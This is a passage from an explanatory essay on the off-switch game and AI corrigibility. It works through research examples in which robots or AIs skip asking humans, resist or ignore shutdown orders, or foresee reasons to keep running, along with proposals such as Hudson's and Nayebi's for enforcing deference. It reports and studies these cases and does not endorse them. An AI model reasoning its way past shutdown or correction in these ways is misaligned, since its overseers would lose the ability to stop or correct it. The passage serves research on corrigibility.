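| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code, because the user can then infer from a question that the code is new-version. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask, and that giving the user more information can make the best assistant ask less often.

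Acting without asking serves the user better here, as it does when the car ignores a toddler. In each of these models, a robot with sound beliefs bypasses the human only when doing so gives her a better result on average. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot's beliefs are unsound.

### A reversed sign

In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it treats the risky option as worth 2 + 52θ.

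The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky option. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human recommends. She loses 50 when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. These losses lower her average by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in every other case, so her average is negative whatever she does.

Letting her tell the robot to shut down, which gives a reward of 0, doesn't help. The faulty robot may correctly infer θ from her instruction, but in its model stopping isn't the best action for any θ. In terms of the off-switch game, every value of U that the robot's model allows is positive, so max(U, 0) equals U and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

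She does better if the designer programs the robot to shut down whenever she tells it to. She can then ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that ignores her. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot still has an incentive to avoid situations where she can give the order. Offering robots a large reward for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too, so she gets nothing.

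Carey's example is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about θ and the right reward function for each θ. He objects that people most need a shutdown button when the designers have made a mistake somewhere else. He wanted a small module that engineers could verify separately and that the robot would have no incentive to remove, but he left open how to build it.

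### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even without a programming error of this kind. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by giving the human a chance to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might prefer to keep running, learn from those first, and then decide. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference.

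Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that considers three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. In invented numbers, filling the world with the right product is worth 1 and filling it with the wrong one is worth 0. If the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to do what they want, which is worth 0.8 whichever possibility is true.

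| AI's option | Average value by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Choose red paperclips or yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let the programmer switch it off | 0.8 |
| Keep running, find out which is right, then make it | 1 |

The AI would accept being switched off if it didn't have the last option, but with that option it prefers to keep running unless finding out would reduce its reward by more than 0.2. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not to let them stop it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist now.

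This would be harmless if people really wanted one of the three products. Yudkowsky worries about an AI whose rule for learning values is wrong, so that it reaches the wrong conclusion however much evidence it receives. Such an AI would gather the information it considered relevant and then act on its conclusion. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that a learner might work out in advance what its rule will lead it to conclude. It could then ignore people who told it that the learning process itself had gone wrong.

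### Russell's replies

Alexander published Russell's replies to this argument, along with Yudkowsky's answers. Alexander had written that a rule for learning preferences only moves the problem up a level, because someone still has to get the rule right the first time. Russell objected that by this standard computer science has never made any progress. Someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write a method for finding it and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning human preferences would probably be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that an AI with a wrong rule would be no easier to stop just because the rule was about people.

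Russell also argued that the AI would begin with a weak prior and converge gradually. As long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing, and it should never become absolutely certain of something false. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when this will happen.

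In his most interesting reply, Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action that the AI could propose. If this is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the off-switch argument applies here too, and the AI should let people decide.

This works if the AI considers it possible that staying on would be a mistake under at least one reward. An order to shut down is then evidence for that reward. In the paperclip example, staying on is best under both of the remaining theories, so the order gives the AI no reason to shut down, as with Carey's faulty robot. The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac designed to be easy to redirect has the same limit, because people can redirect it only towards a goal it already considers possible.

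Russell said that the AI in the example could end up certain of such a bad goal only if its designer had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in three colours. He added that a small error might not matter. If the prior excludes a person's true reward but includes one that would give her 99.9% as much, an AI that maximised the second would probably still serve her far better than she could serve herself.

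Yudkowsky replied that any rule people currently know how to state would lead to an average reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything of value. A perfect rule might produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but if its designers had left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

Alexander concluded that Russell is right unless an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky is right. They disagree less about incentives than this suggests, since Russell accepts that an AI with a fixed, known objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. They mainly disagree about how close a learning rule will get to the right reward. Russell's 99.9% describes how well the person does, and a learned reward that looks similar to the right one doesn't guarantee that she does well. Carey's faulty reward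 function, for example, differs from the right one by a single sign. More data won't necessarily correct a wrong rule, because behaviour alone can't separate a person's wishes from her biases.

### Repeated play and the cost of asking

The off-switch game also lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, but here it has 99 rounds left in which the second action might be useful. If that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on to propose it is worth 49.5 on average, while shutting down is worth 0. The best robot therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next.

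Letting the human also say "wait" is a small change to the game that fixes this. She will say it whenever she rejects one proposal but would like to see others. If she orders the robot to shut down instead, it can infer that nothing it could propose is worth having, so it has no reason to continue.

Longer games also make it harder for people to judge the robot's proposals, which may be plans with many steps and branches. If the robot expects people to make more mistakes, it has more reason to disregard their orders. It could ask about one small step at a time, but a reader of the post doubted that this would be safe. The reader's extreme example was people approving individual bits sent over the internet without understanding what the bits would do.

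Asking about every step also takes up people's time. In the example of the old papers, waiting for a rational Harriet gains 10(1 − p), so if each question reduces that gain by 0.5, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.95. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should switch itself off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

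They found that the robots in their examples usually failed cautiously. The robot with 100 rounds disobeys the shutdown order, but it doesn't carry out the proposal that the human rejected. This is reassuring if the robot's beliefs are sound, but Carey's faulty robot takes the very risk that the human told it not to take. In a comment on the post, Gleave describes an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is biased against admitting how plain her tastes are.

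Gleave thinks any method can fail if people implement it badly, and that strict corrigibility may not even be desirable. He sees assistance games and corrigibility as two extremes, one aimed at maximising a person's reward and the other at never acting wrongly, even when the model is wrong. He thinks a practical system needs some of both, and that nobody has a good theory of how to combine them.

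### Deference as a separate goal

Some researchers have tried to make a machine accept correction whatever it believes about the reward. The off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person, and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls building such an AI a difficult open problem. Hudson proposes a method that can make AIs with many other goals accept correction too.

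Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an AI, disabling its off switch subtracts 1, and its developer will tell it to stop. Ignoring the order would be worth 10, disabling the switch 9, and obeying 0. Hudson's method scores each action as if the AI were free to ignore orders, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting them. Leaving the switch alone and accepting orders now scores 10.1, while disabling the switch scores at most 9.1. The method works only if the AI maximizes only its immediate score and interfering with the switch lowers that score. Hudson tested it in two small grid simulations.

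*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead makes deference the first of five separate priorities. The AI adds up its scores on all five, weighted so that no lower priority can outweigh deference. The weights below are invented, but they meet the paper's conditions if task values lie between −10 and 10 and any side effect incurs the full penalty.

| Priority | Score | Weight |
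|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 43 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch works as well as before, down to −1 if not | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if it leaves other options open, down to −1 if not | 21 |
| Task | Value to the human | 1 |

An AI that acts alone instead of waiting loses 2 × 43, or 86, on deference. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20, or 85, on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, and bypassing the switch can't improve its score on access, so it always waits. Harriet's robot would wait even if it were certain that she wanted the papers gone and would stop it by mistake. Reversing the sign of the task reward, as in Carey's example, would not change this.

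The AI does worse because of this whenever asking is unnecessary. In the file-deletion example, it would always ask and earn 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi considers it a strength that the AI also waits for imperfect humans, but the self-driving car would then wait for the toddler, unless its designer had excluded toddlers as supervisors.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible AI can still do more harm than good, since people may approve harmful actions. To guarantee a benefit on average, he assumes that the human stops the AI whenever she expects, given what she knows, that the action would be worse than shutting down. He also assumes that shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

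Developers would probably have to train an AI to estimate the five scores, and its estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of these errors, and that larger gaps between the weights lower this limit. This covers small errors, but a reversed sign in the deference score could be as damaging as the one Carey described. Still, whether the AI waited for approval is much easier to specify and check than everything a person might want. In the game, waiting and acting are separate, clearly labeled moves, but a real assistant takes thousands of small steps, and someone has to decide which need approval. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi says the results are not a "turn-key solution" for current language models and the next step is to find ways of learning the five scores in practice.
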